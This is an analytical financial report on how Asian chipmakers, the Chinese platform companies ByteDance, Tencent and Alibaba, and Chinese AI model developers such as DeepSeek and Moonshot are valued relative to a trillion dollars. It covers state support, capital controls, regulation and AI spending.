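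At €600 billion, ASML was worth about 62 times its 2025 profit. If investors valued it at 32 times profit, as they did Nvidia in June, it would need to earn about €27 billion a year to be worth a trillion dollars, nearly three times what it earned in 2025. It therefore needs several years of growth, while SK hynix would only need to persuade investors that its present profits will last.

### Decades of state support

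Taiwan's government built the country's chip industry from a research institute. It founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute in 1973, and in 1976 the institute licensed an ageing chip process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to lead the institute. Chang founded TSMC in 1987. The state provided about half of its capital and the Dutch electronics company Philips more than a quarter, and officials pressed Taiwanese business families to supply the rest.

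Chang's business plan mattered as much as the money. TSMC would not design its own chips, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. At the time, most large chip companies owned their factories and saw little business in making chips for others, so TSMC faced no strong established competitor as it grew. Its customers, including Nvidia from the late 1990s, grew with it.

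South Korea's government supported family-controlled conglomerates by steering cheap loans to them through banks it controlled and by protecting their home market. Samsung entered the memory chip business in 1983 with a design licensed from Micron, and profits from the group's other companies covered its early losses. In 1986 the government organised a joint project in which Samsung and its local rivals developed a new generation of memory. Samsung kept building factories through downturns when American and Japanese competitors cut back, and by the early 1990s it led the world in working memory.

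SK hynix nearly went bankrupt a quarter of a century ago, as APA's *SK Hynix wertvollster Börsenwert Südkoreas* (2026) describes. It began in 1983 as Hyundai's chip business, and after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 the government pushed it to merge with LG's. The merged company couldn't pay its debts, and its creditors, several of them state-owned banks, rescued it. The United States treated the rescue as a subsidy and in 2003 imposed a duty of about 44% on the company's memory chips. The SK group took control in 2012, and a year later the company introduced the first HBM with AMD, long before AI created a large market for it.

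Foreign companies contributed more to ASML's development than the Dutch state did. Philips and the equipment maker ASM International founded it in 1984. American government laboratories did much of the early research on EUV in a programme that Intel and other chipmakers funded and ASML joined in 1999. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of ASML and helped fund its research. Chipmakers started using EUV machines in mass production around 2019, after two decades of development.

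State support alone doesn't explain these results. Taiwan's government also encouraged a memory industry, which lost billions of dollars in the late 2000s and never caught up with South Korea's. Intel has had EUV machines, large American subsidies and decades of experience, but still trails TSMC in contract chipmaking.

Manufacturing skill is hard to buy because much of it comes from volume. Every process produces some faulty chips, and engineers find the causes by studying large numbers of wafers. The company with the most orders therefore learns fastest, which raises its share of working chips, lowers its costs and attracts more orders. TSMC can also outspend almost anyone. It planned capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026 and had nearly 20 factories under construction. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chipmaking project, TeraFab, but Wei said that TSMC was negotiating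 to take part and would insist on running the factory.

### Dependence on the United States

Customers based in North America provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, which gives the American government considerable power over a company it doesn't own. Under the threat of tariffs, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion in 2025. Its factories abroad cost more to run than those in Taiwan, and managers expect them to reduce gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, for several years. That margin fell 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter to 66.4%. The reduction is small at present, but Taiwan also loses part of the investment and skilled work that its industrial policy was meant to attract.

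The American government also influences where these companies can sell. The light source in ASML's EUV machines comes from its subsidiary in San Diego, so American export law applies to the machines, and ASML has never been allowed to ship one to China. In December, ASML's investors worried about the MATCH Act, an American bill that would press allied countries to restrict older machines too. Samsung and SK hynix need American permission to import equipment for their memory factories in China.

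American decisions about Nvidia and data centres affect South Korean share prices within hours, even when Samsung and SK hynix have done nothing new. On 6 November, SK hynix's shares fell 10.44% and South Korea's main share index fell more than 6% on concern about tighter American rules for AI data centres, according to *Samsung and SK hynix Lose 2,000 Trillion Won* (Song, 2026, in Korean). On 2 December, the index gave up most of a 3% gain before a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, who had reportedly acknowledged that AI chips had been diverted to China, according to *KOSPI pares 3% intraday gain as Nvidia CEO's testimony weighs* (Park, 2026).

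### If AI spending falls

The two memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, would suffer most from a fall in AI spending, because their profits come mainly from high prices. Kwon reports that a standard memory chip for personal computers cost $1.65 in April 2025 and $27.50 in October 2026, nearly 17 times as much. The nine largest technology companies are expected to raise their spending on AI equipment from $465 billion in 2025 to $957 billion in 2026. Memory makers moved production to HBM and server memory to meet that demand, so ordinary memory ran short as well.

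The shortage already hurts Samsung's other businesses. Its phone and network division lost 600 billion won (about $450 million) in the third quarter, while the memory it buys for phones cost 263% more than in 2025. Its television and appliance business lost another 200 billion won.

New factories should start to deliver significant volumes in late 2027 or early 2028, an industry source told Kwon. If AI companies are still increasing their spending then, the extra supply may bring prices down only gradually. If they are cutting back, prices could fall as fast as they rose. The memory industry has gone through such cycles before, and they drove most American memory makers out of business, leaving only Micron.

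On Friday 20 November 2026, Nvidia fell 14% and Micron almost 14%. The following Monday SK hynix opened lower again, at about 1.08 million won a share, which valued it at roughly $600 billion, less than half its value in June. *Chip Shock from America* (Yoon, 2026, in Korean) attributed the fall mainly to doubts that AI companies could keep financing such large investments. Yet South Korea's exports doubled in November from a year earlier to more than $121.6 billion, led by chips (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*). Chip sales hadn't weakened, so the fall in share prices reflected investors' fears about the future.

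South Korea's government can do little about such a fall. Lee Hyo-jin reported hopes that it would activate a fund of about 20 trillion won to stabilise the stock market. Samsung and SK hynix had lost 249 trillion won of market value in five days in mid-November (Lee Jeong-a, 2026, *Samsung and SK hynix Fall Below 2,000 Trillion Won*, in Korean).

TSMC is less exposed than the memory makers. Its customers design their chips for its processes and can't easily switch manufacturers, so it doesn't depend on a daily market price. It would still have expensive factories to fill if orders for AI processors dropped. A drop would affect ASML later, since chipmakers order its machines well in advance, but its shares are expensive relative to its profit and so could fall further.

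### What a model developer could copy

The three chipmakers show that a company outside the United States can be worth a trillion dollars. SK hynix reached that value on the Seoul exchange weeks before it listed in New York. Foreign investors own roughly 70% of TSMC and about half of Samsung, even though both companies have their headquarters, managers and main factories in Asia.

A model developer would find most of TSMC's rise hard to repeat. TSMC was worth more than $500 billion in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, because it made chips for phones and computers. It pays for its factories out of profit, which a young model developer does not yet have. TSMC took 37 years to reach a trillion dollars. Anthropic took about five, but its customers can switch to a competitor much more easily than TSMC's can.

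The chipmakers also gain when American laboratories grow, while French, Canadian and Chinese developers have to compete with those laboratories for customers. ASML and Samsung have invested in the French developer Mistral, but their business depends far more on Mistral's American competitors.

Samsung's early history offers the closest parallel for AI models. It entered an established industry late, with licensed technology, and survived years of losses because the wider Samsung group covered them. Among today's AI companies outside the United States, the Chinese platform companies are best placed to follow that course because their older businesses can cover the losses.

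## ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in China

Among platform companies outside the United States, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are the closest to a trillion-dollar valuation. ByteDance, which Fortune says started in a rented Beijing apartment in 2012, owns TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and Doubao, China's most popular chatbot. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat, which has 1.45 billion monthly active accounts including its Chinese version, and sells games, advertising and payment services. Alibaba owns the shopping app Taobao and a large cloud business.

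The table gives the size of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. The Tencent and Alibaba results cover the third quarter of 2026 and are converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. They come from Tencent's *Results for the Three and Nine Months Ended 30 September 2026* and from the Chinese article *Cloud Profit Doubles, Ten Billion Goes into Qwen* (Rao, 2026). ByteDance does not publish its accounts, so its figures come from people who have seen them.

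| | ByteDance | Tencent | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $400 billion (buyback, November 2026) | about $700 billion (end of 2025) | about $350 billion (end of 2025) |
| Revenue | $120 billion (first half of 2026) | $30.9 billion | $40.5 billion |
| Revenue growth over a year | about 30% | 8% | 10% |
| Profit | $20 billion (first half of 2026) | $9.9 billion, adjusted | $3.0 billion, adjusted |
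| Capital expenditure | more than 200 billion yuan, or $30 billion (budget for 2026) | $12.1 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | not published | –$10.3 billion | –$5.1 billion |

Tencent's and Alibaba's shares fell in the first half of 2026. Cao (2026), in *Will share buy-backs help Chinese big tech companies rescue battered valuations?*, reported in July that both companies were buying back shares to restore investors' confidence. Tencent has about 9 billion shares, so it would be worth a trillion dollars at roughly HK$866 a share, 45% above its price at the end of 2025. Alibaba would need to reach around HK$400 a share, nearly three times its end-2025 price.

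### ByteDance at ten times its profit

In November 2026 ByteDance offered to buy back up to $6 billion of shares from investors at $241.35 each, which values the company at about $400 billion, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026). Its net profit in the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that rate it would earn $40 billion a year, so the buyback price values ByteDance at about ten times its annual profit.

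Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the obvious American comparison for ByteDance because it also depends on advertising in social apps. In November 2025 Meta was worth $1.49 trillion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok owner ByteDance’s valuation hits $480bn after share sale (report)*. It had earned about $35 billion in the first half of that year, so its value was 21 times its annualized profit. ByteDance earned a little over $21 billion in the same half, and even the $480 billion valuation in the November share sale was only about 11 times its annualized profit. The gap remained in November 2026, when Meta was worth more than $1 trillion, at least 16 times the $60.5 billion it earned in 2025.

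If ByteDance were valued at 21 times its profit, as Meta is, it would be worth about $840 billion. At that multiple, it would need a fifth more profit to reach $1 trillion.

Some investors have already paid well above the buyback price. The investment firm General Atlantic sold ByteDance shares in February 2026 at a valuation of $550 billion, and by June private trades implied more than $600 billion, according to the Chinese article *ByteDance's Buyback at a $400 Billion Valuation* (TMTPost, 2026). These valuations are 14 to 15 times profit. Some bankers considered a trillion-dollar valuation entirely possible.

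Neither set of prices is very reliable. The sale at a $480 billion valuation was for a small block of shares, which the seller had priced at about $200 million, as Bloomberg's *ByteDance’s Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025) reported, and several bidders competed for it. ByteDance's own offer covers up to 1.5% of the company, but ByteDance chose the price and saves money if it is low. TMTPost argued that the company keeps its official price cautious so that investors don't expect more than its profits can support.

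### Why investors pay less for Chinese companies

ByteDance's investors can't sell their shares on an exchange, so they have to wait for a buyback or find a private buyer. Buyers of unlisted shares usually want a lower price because of this, and valuers often take off 20% to 30%. Without a discount of that size, $400 billion would become about $500 billion to $570 billion, which is still far below $840 billion.

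ByteDance may not list for years. It promised outside shareholders that it would list or let them sell back their whole stakes by a set date, and it now proposes to postpone that date by four years, to 11 December 2030. It has little choice, because global institutions own about 60% of the company by its own account, and buying out that stake would take about $240 billion at the buyback price, or six years of profit. ByteDance's board concluded in May that a listing was unlikely soon because the company's value would keep rising, according to TMTPost. Staying private also spares ByteDance from publishing accounts while AI spending reduces its profits.

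Foreign investors in all three companies also have a weak form of ownership. Chinese law limits foreign ownership of internet businesses, so the companies use a structure called a variable interest entity. Chinese citizens, often the founders, own the company that holds the operating licences. A separate holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, signs contracts that give it control of the licensed company and a right to its profits. Foreigners buy shares in the holding company, so their claim on the business depends on those contracts, which Chinese courts might refuse to enforce and the government could forbid.

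Investors have lost money through this structure. In 2011 Yahoo, an American shareholder in Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had moved the payment service Alipay out of the group and into a company he controlled. Ma said Chinese licensing rules required the move. In July 2021 the government banned foreign capital, including through such contracts, from companies that taught school subjects for profit, and the largest of them lost about 90% of their value. The structure adds to the damage when investors lose trust in the government, but it can't explain why valuations rise and fall. Chinese internet companies have used it since 2000, and Tencent had it when its value came close to a trillion dollars.

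China's capital controls limit mainland savers' ability to buy these companies' shares. A mainland resident may exchange only $50,000 a year into foreign currency. Mainland investors can buy Tencent and Alibaba, but not ByteDance, through a link with the Hong Kong exchange, which has daily limits and requires individuals to have at least 500,000 yuan. When a company's shares trade both on the mainland and in Hong Kong, the mainland price has usually been higher, often by 20% to 50%, because savers there have fewer alternatives. This gap is good evidence that the controls depress Hong Kong prices. PetroChina's value briefly reached $1 trillion in 2007 based on its higher mainland share price. The controls do less to stop the companies from moving profits into or out of China, since Tencent spent more than HK$100 billion on its own shares in 2024 and more than 30% of ByteDance's revenue comes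 from outside China.

A 2024 American law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations by January 2025 or face a ban. By March 2025, when ByteDance bought back shares at a $315 billion valuation, its value had largely recovered from those threats, according to Reuters reporting in Bamboo Works' *BRIEF: ByteDance reaches $315 billion valuation in latest share buyback*. The dispute largely ended in January 2026, when a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over TikTok's American user data and security. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture. General Atlantic's sale at a $550 billion valuation followed a few weeks later, which suggests that the dispute had held the price down.

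However, TikTok's American business is too small to account for most of the discount. TMTPost cites an estimate that its US advertising revenue will reach $13.4 billion in 2026. That is about 6% of ByteDance's revenue at the pace of the first half. The larger fear was probably that other countries would follow the American example. TikTok's international advertising and shopping businesses drove much of ByteDance's 30% growth, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026).

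Low prices at home limit what the companies can earn from their technology. In May 2024 ByteDance and Alibaba cut the prices of some AI models by more than 95%, and both offer their chatbots free. Tencent's work assistant WorkBuddy has more than 10 million daily users, who use over 100 trillion tokens (small units of text) a day. Its annualised revenue is just over $500 million, according to the Chinese article *Tencent Puts Another 81.4 Billion Yuan into AI* (Li, 2026). That is about 1.4 cents per million tokens, compared with list prices of several dollars for American laboratories' best models. The comparison is rough because many WorkBuddy users pay nothing and repeated text costs little to process.

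Shopping has the same problem. Alibaba's income from merchants' advertising and commissions fell 7% in the second quarter of 2026, though it would have risen 1% without a change in how the company accounts for its marketing incentives, according to its *June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026, in Chinese). Price competition is a good explanation for Alibaba's thin profits but not for ByteDance's discount, since ByteDance has the lowest multiple of the three companies despite growing about three times as fast as Alibaba and Tencent.

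### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

In late October 2020 Alibaba was worth about $860 billion. Its affiliate Ant Group, the owner of Alipay, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the world's largest IPO. On 24 October Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

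Other regulators then acted against much of the industry. The competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021 for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites. In July, days after the ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later, having lost more than 80% of its value. The ban on foreign money in tutoring also came in July 2021. In August 2021 the government limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week, and it approved no new games between July 2021 and April 2022. By October 2022 Alibaba was worth about a fifth of its peak value.

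The government had real complaints. Alibaba's exclusivity demands hurt small merchants, and Ant arranged large amounts of consumer credit while keeping little of the risk. Investors suffered more from the speed and secrecy of the government's decisions. They could estimate the cost of a $2.8 billion fine but not the chance that officials would abolish a business over a weekend, as they did with tutoring.

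The campaign wound down during 2022, but investors' fears have outlasted it. In December 2023 regulators published draft limits on spending in online games, and Tencent lost 12% of its value in one day, although officials withdrew the draft a month later. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, and The Standard's *ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US312b valuation* linked that public endorsement to hopes of government support.

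### How Tencent missed a trillion

Tencent provides the best test of these explanations because it nearly reached a trillion dollars. On 25 January 2021 its shares closed at HK$766.50, which valued it at about $950 billion. Mainland investors put a record sum of about HK$310 billion into Hong Kong shares that month, and Tencent was a favourite. A high share price during such an inflow is what we would expect if capital controls normally hold prices down.

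| Date | Tencent's value | Adjusted annual profit | Value divided by profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | about $950 billion | 123 billion yuan (2020) | 50 |
| October 2022 | about $250 billion | 116 billion yuan (2022) | 16 |
| End of 2025 | about $700 billion | about 260 billion yuan (2025) | 19 |

Tencent's adjusted profit, which leaves out gains on investments and some other items, fell by only 6% between 2020 and 2022, while its market value fell by almost three-quarters. Nearly all of that drop in value came from investors paying less for each yuan of profit.

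By the end of 2021 Tencent's shares had fallen 40% from their January peak, while Meta's had risen 23% over the year. Tencent's profit was about the same as in 2020, so the campaign is the most likely reason for the fall. In 2022 interest rates rose and technology shares fell around the world. Meta lost about three-quarters of its value between September 2021 and November 2022, a fall as steep as Tencent's over the whole period. Chinese policy therefore explains why Tencent's shares began to fall in 2021, but only part of their later decline.

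Tencent's valuation in January 2021 was also fragile. It was 50 times profit, so investors were counting on years of fast growth, and any bad news from the government would have hurt it. Tencent wouldn't need such optimism to reach a trillion dollars today. Its adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026 annualizes to about $40 billion, so a trillion dollars would be 25 times profit, half the 2021 multiple.

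Tencent's multiple at the end of 2025 was 19, almost as high as Meta's, even though Tencent has the same contractual structure, government and home market as ByteDance. Those shared factors therefore probably don't explain ByteDance's lower valuation. At Tencent's multiple, ByteDance would have been worth about $760 billion. The main differences between the two companies are that ByteDance is unlisted and still faces doubts about TikTok. ByteDance can change only the first, by going public.

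### What the three spend on AI

ByteDance planned in late 2025 to spend 160 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026. By May it had raised its budget to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). One reason was the rising price of memory chips, which also increased profits at Samsung and SK hynix. A larger share of the money now goes to Chinese chips, partly because the government wants companies to buy them and partly because the supply of American chips could stop.

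TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) reported in September that banks had offered ByteDance enough for it to enlarge a planned loan to $29.6 billion, nearly as much as its AI budget for the year. ByteDance is also using equity to recruit. It plans to give its AI staff 300 million shares that track the value of the AI business alone, so that researchers can profit from AI even if the rest of the company doesn't grow.

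The spending has already cut ByteDance's profit margin, from 21% in 2024 to 16.7% in the first half of 2026. At the old margin it would have earned about $25 billion in that half instead of $20 billion, and the same multiple of ten, applied to annualized profit, would have valued it at about $500 billion. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, doesn't expect it to match the best AI companies before 2029 or 2030, according to TMTPost, so the spending will probably reduce profit for several more years.

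Tencent had been the most cautious of the three. In the third quarter of 2025 its capital expenditure was 13.0 billion yuan and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was 58.5 billion, according to Tencent (2025). A year later its quarterly capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times as much, and its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion. Its operations brought in only 2.6 billion yuan because it paid suppliers in advance for computing power. It also paid 65.1 billion for equipment and about 6.6 billion for media content and leases.

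That swing of about $19 billion in one quarter hardly shows in Tencent's headline profit, which rose 0.8%. Operating profit fell 7%, but larger gains on investments offset the fall. Tencent writes off the cost of chips and servers over several years, so more of that cost will reduce future profits.

Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, down from 67.8 billion in the second but 60% more than a year earlier. Its free cash outflow grew from 21.8 billion to 34.5 billion yuan over the year, according to Eastmoney's *Alibaba's Free Cash Outflow Widens to 34.5 Billion Yuan* (2026, in Chinese). Its net profit tripled to 64.5 billion yuan, mostly because its stakes in other companies rose in value. Excluding those gains, it earned 19.9 billion, below the 26.6 billion analysts expected.

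Alibaba's cloud business earned 8.8 billion yuan in the quarter before interest, tax and some other items, and its revenue grew 53%. The division that develops the Qwen models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan. Each new user of a free chatbot adds to computing costs, so the loss grows as more people use it, until customers pay.

In August Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares and said it would spend all of the money on AI. A month earlier it had been buying back shares to support the price. The change suggests that Alibaba either expects a better return from AI than from its own shares or needs more cash than it had planned for. At the end of June it had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments, before subtracting its debts. That would cover about three years of outflows at the recent pace.

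Tencent and Alibaba together spent 131.9 billion yuan (almost $20 billion) in the third quarter, about a fourth of what Amazon alone can spend in three months. Even that is straining their cash flow, and some of the equipment they buy is less capable.

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors in November that changes in countries' rules on computing power might lead the company to scale back its long-term building plans. He expected spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. The company kept its target of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, with a profit margin of 20%, which would mean about $20 billion of profit before tax. After roughly a fifth in tax, and at Nvidia's June multiple of 32 times earnings, the cloud business would be worth about $500 billion. The rest of Alibaba,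 including its shopping businesses, would have to be worth about the same for the company to reach a trillion dollars.

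## DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax in China

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax are China's leading independent model developers. They have no shopping site or games business to pay for their models, so they depend on investors, as Anthropic did in its early years. In late November 2026 the four were together worth about $160 billion, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's value at its IPO.

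The revenue figures in the table are estimates from September 2026, and yuan amounts are converted at that month's rate of about 6.76 to the dollar.

| Company | Value | Money raised in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Revenue multiple | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | about $81 billion (private round, September) | about $15 billion | $0.5 billion | 163 | Shanghai, planned for 2027 |
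| Moonshot AI | about $50 billion (private round, October) | more than $2 billion before the latest round | $1.0 billion | 50 | Hong Kong, planned for early 2027 |
| Z.ai | $66 billion (early September), about $20 billion (27 November) | about $560 million at its IPO | $1.8 billion | 37, then 11 | Hong Kong, since January 2026 |
| MiniMax | about $5 billion (27 November) | about $2.7 billion | $0.8 billion | 6 | Hong Kong, since January 2026 |

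Stock market investors value MiniMax and Z.ai at 6 to 11 times revenue, while private investors agreed to value Moonshot at 50 times and DeepSeek at 163 times. The difference is partly due to timing, because both private prices were negotiated before the listed companies' shares slumped in the autumn. At Z.ai's late-November multiple, Moonshot would be worth about $11 billion.

### Two listed developers and two preparing to list

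Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share. By early September it had a market value of $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). On 27 November its shares rose almost 20% to HK$350.40, according to National Business Daily's *Zhipu and MiniMax Both Jump More Than 18%* (2026, in Chinese). At that price, the roughly 440 million shares it had after its IPO would be worth about $20 billion. Its market value is higher if it has issued more shares since then, but it would need more than three times as many to match September's value.

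MiniMax, based in Shanghai, makes language models, the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. It listed a day after Z.ai, at HK$165 a share, and its shares fell below that price in October. According to its monthly share return for October, it had 352 million shares, which were worth about $5 billion at the price of 27 November. On 4 December the shares rose by as much as 48% after the company released its M4 model, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Finally Releases Its 2.74-Trillion-Parameter Model* (2026, in Chinese). If the price had not changed between 27 November and that rise, the company would have been worth about $7 billion at the day's high.

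In July, just as early shareholders became free to sell, MiniMax set out to raise HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) for computing infrastructure (Hsiao, 2026, *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*). Its share return shows that HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds fall due in 2027 and can be exchanged for 19.4 million shares, or HK$335 a share. Unless the share price roughly triples from its November level, the bondholders will want cash instead, a repayment equal to about a sixth of MiniMax's market value on 27 November.

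Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in early 2023. Its open-weight model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reported that a fundraising round then under way might value the company at more than $30 billion. Seven weeks later its valuation had reached $50 billion. Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September and hopes to raise $3 billion, which would be about 6% of the company at that valuation. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, reported that the company aims to list in the first quarter of 2027.

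DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng, which paid for its research from 2023. Its R1 model became famous in January 2025 because it came close to the best American models at a much lower cost. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026.

### A tenth of the revenue

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, compared the annualised revenue of American and Chinese AI companies in September 2026. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report, gives Rhodium's estimates as $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI, about $4 billion for ByteDance and $2.4 billion for Alibaba. The table above lists the estimates for the four independent Chinese developers. The six Chinese companies had combined annualised revenue of $10.5 billion, a tenth of the total for the two American companies. The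 four independent developers accounted for $4.1 billion, about one twenty-sixth of the American total.

These figures annualise one month's revenue, and some are more reliable than others. Z.ai gave its figure to investors, but ByteDance and DeepSeek publish no accounts, so any number for them is an outside estimate. Putting OpenAI on Anthropic's gross accounting basis would raise the American total by perhaps $16 billion, and including Tencent and Baidu would raise the Chinese total. These corrections are too small to change the conclusion that OpenAI and Anthropic earned about ten times as much as the Chinese companies.

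MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $117 million, more than in all of 2025. That is about $20 million a month, whereas its annualised revenue of $800 million for August implies about $67 million that month. Revenue may have grown that fast, but MiniMax cut its prices sharply in October, and Apple removed the company's chat app from sale in November over sexual content, so August may not be a reliable guide to the rest of the year.

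By another estimate, the annualised AI revenue of Chinese companies rose from about $4 billion to $13 billion in eight months, or about 16% a month. Moonshot's own figures make such growth believable, since they rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June and $1 billion in September. This estimate would also be consistent with Rhodium's lower total if it covered more companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew faster, rising about sevenfold in the seven months to July. Chinese developers were probably gaining on OpenAI while falling further behind Anthropic.

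### Why DeepSeek's multiple could be 70 or 163

China Money Network gives DeepSeek a revenue multiple of 163, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. The 163 can be reproduced by dividing a valuation of 550 billion yuan ($81.4 billion) by revenue of $500 million. That valuation includes the 50 billion yuan DeepSeek was seeking to raise. The same article also gives the valuation before the new money, 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), which would make the multiple 148.

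Other estimates put the multiple at only about 70. Using the valuation from DeepSeek's first round in June, 350 billion to 400 billion yuan, would lower the multiple only to between 104 and 118, so the estimates of 70 are probably based on higher revenue, about $740 million at the June valuation or $1.2 billion at the September one. Either figure is possible, because DeepSeek has never published its revenue and the estimates start from a very small base. At any of these multiples, investors are paying for sales DeepSeek may make years from now.

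The American multiples have a similar weakness. They imply that each company is worth nearly $1.4 trillion, more than the valuation in the latest known sale of either company's shares.

### What holds revenue down

All four developers release open-weight models. A company can run Kimi K3 on its own servers without paying Moonshot. If it rents the model from a cloud provider instead, Moonshot earns money only if it has an agreement with that provider. In September, Moonshot was negotiating such agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Otherwise, open-weight developers earn most of their money by helping businesses install the models and by renting out machines to run them, according to *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*

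In return, the models spread quickly. ITPro's *Open weight models are closing the capability gap with frontier models* cites figures from OpenRouter showing that the share of work on its platform done by OpenAI, Google and other leading providers fell from 70% to 30% in a year. OpenRouter is a marketplace of many models that attracts software developers who compare prices, while large companies mostly buy from the laboratories or their cloud partners, so the figures exaggerate the shift in the whole market. Rhodium's revenue estimates are better evidence of which companies customers pay.

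China's government has less reason to worry about this than the developers' shareholders do. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the American Congress, argues that open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. If so, China can benefit greatly from a model even if its developer earns very little.

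Low prices are the next obstacle. ITPro reports that Chinese models typically cost 60% to 90% less than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, so a Chinese developer has to sell 2.5 to 10 times as much to earn the same revenue. In August Z.ai priced GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). MiniMax charges far more for M4, but still little for a flagship model. National Business Daily's *MiniMax Shares Jump More Than 40%* (2026, in Chinese) reported prices in China of 5 yuan per million input tokens and 20 yuan per million output tokens. MiniMax charges only slightly more abroad, at $0.80 and $3.10.

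In February 2026 Z.ai raised the price of its subscription for programmers by at least 30%, when demand exceeded its computing capacity. A developer can raise prices while it has a model that customers particularly want. MiniMax released no new text model for more than four months, then returned in October with a much lower price. More than 500 models were on offer in China by September 2025, so customers who dislike a price rise have plenty of alternatives.

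Price affects gross margin as well as revenue, because every answer a model gives uses computing time. MiniMax's gross margin rose from minus 25% in 2023, when serving customers cost more than they paid, to 23% in the first nine months of 2025. The company still lost $512 million in those nine months on sales of $53 million. Z.ai's margin was about 50% in early 2025, mainly because most of its customers ran the models on their own machines. It earned almost nothing on its cloud service, the part of the business that can grow fastest.

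Better engineering can raise revenue as much as higher prices can, without giving customers a reason to leave. MiniMax says M4 produces up to 1,589 tokens a second on one of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. At that pace, a chip would generate 137 million tokens a day, for which Chinese customers would pay about 2,700 yuan, or $410. Doubling the number of tokens per chip would double that revenue. M4's new method of storing earlier text cuts the memory needed for each token to about a quarter, so one chip can serve more customers at once.

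Sales abroad offer the largest possible gain. More than 70% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue came from outside China, mostly from consumer apps. The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) quotes an analyst who says that winning customers worldwide takes much more capital, which Chinese start-ups find harder to raise at home. Businesses abroad may also worry about sending data to a Chinese company, or about American accusations that Chinese developers trained their models by distillation. They can avoid at least the first problem by running the open weights themselves, but then the developer earns nothing.

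### DeepSeek's first outside money

DeepSeek's first round closed in June 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan, or $7.5 billion. JRJ's *Insiders Confirm DeepSeek Is Preparing a STAR Market IPO* (2026, in Chinese) lists the investors:

- Liang Wenfeng, about 20 billion yuan
- Tencent, about 10 billion
- the battery maker CATL and its affiliates, about 5 billion
- NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital, about 3 billion each
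- two smaller investment firms, about 1.5 billion each
- the National AI Industry Investment Fund, about 0.98 billion

DeepSeek's founder was the largest investor in the company's funding round. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) described his contribution as a controlling share. The commercial investors, unlike the state fund, received no votes, and they agreed not to sell for five years.

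At a valuation of 350 billion to 400 billion yuan, the outsiders' 31 billion bought 8% or 9% of DeepSeek. The state fund's stake was about a quarter of 1%, far too little to outvote Liang. Its votes probably matter more as a formal link between the company and the government. One precedent is ByteDance, where a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and received a seat on its board.

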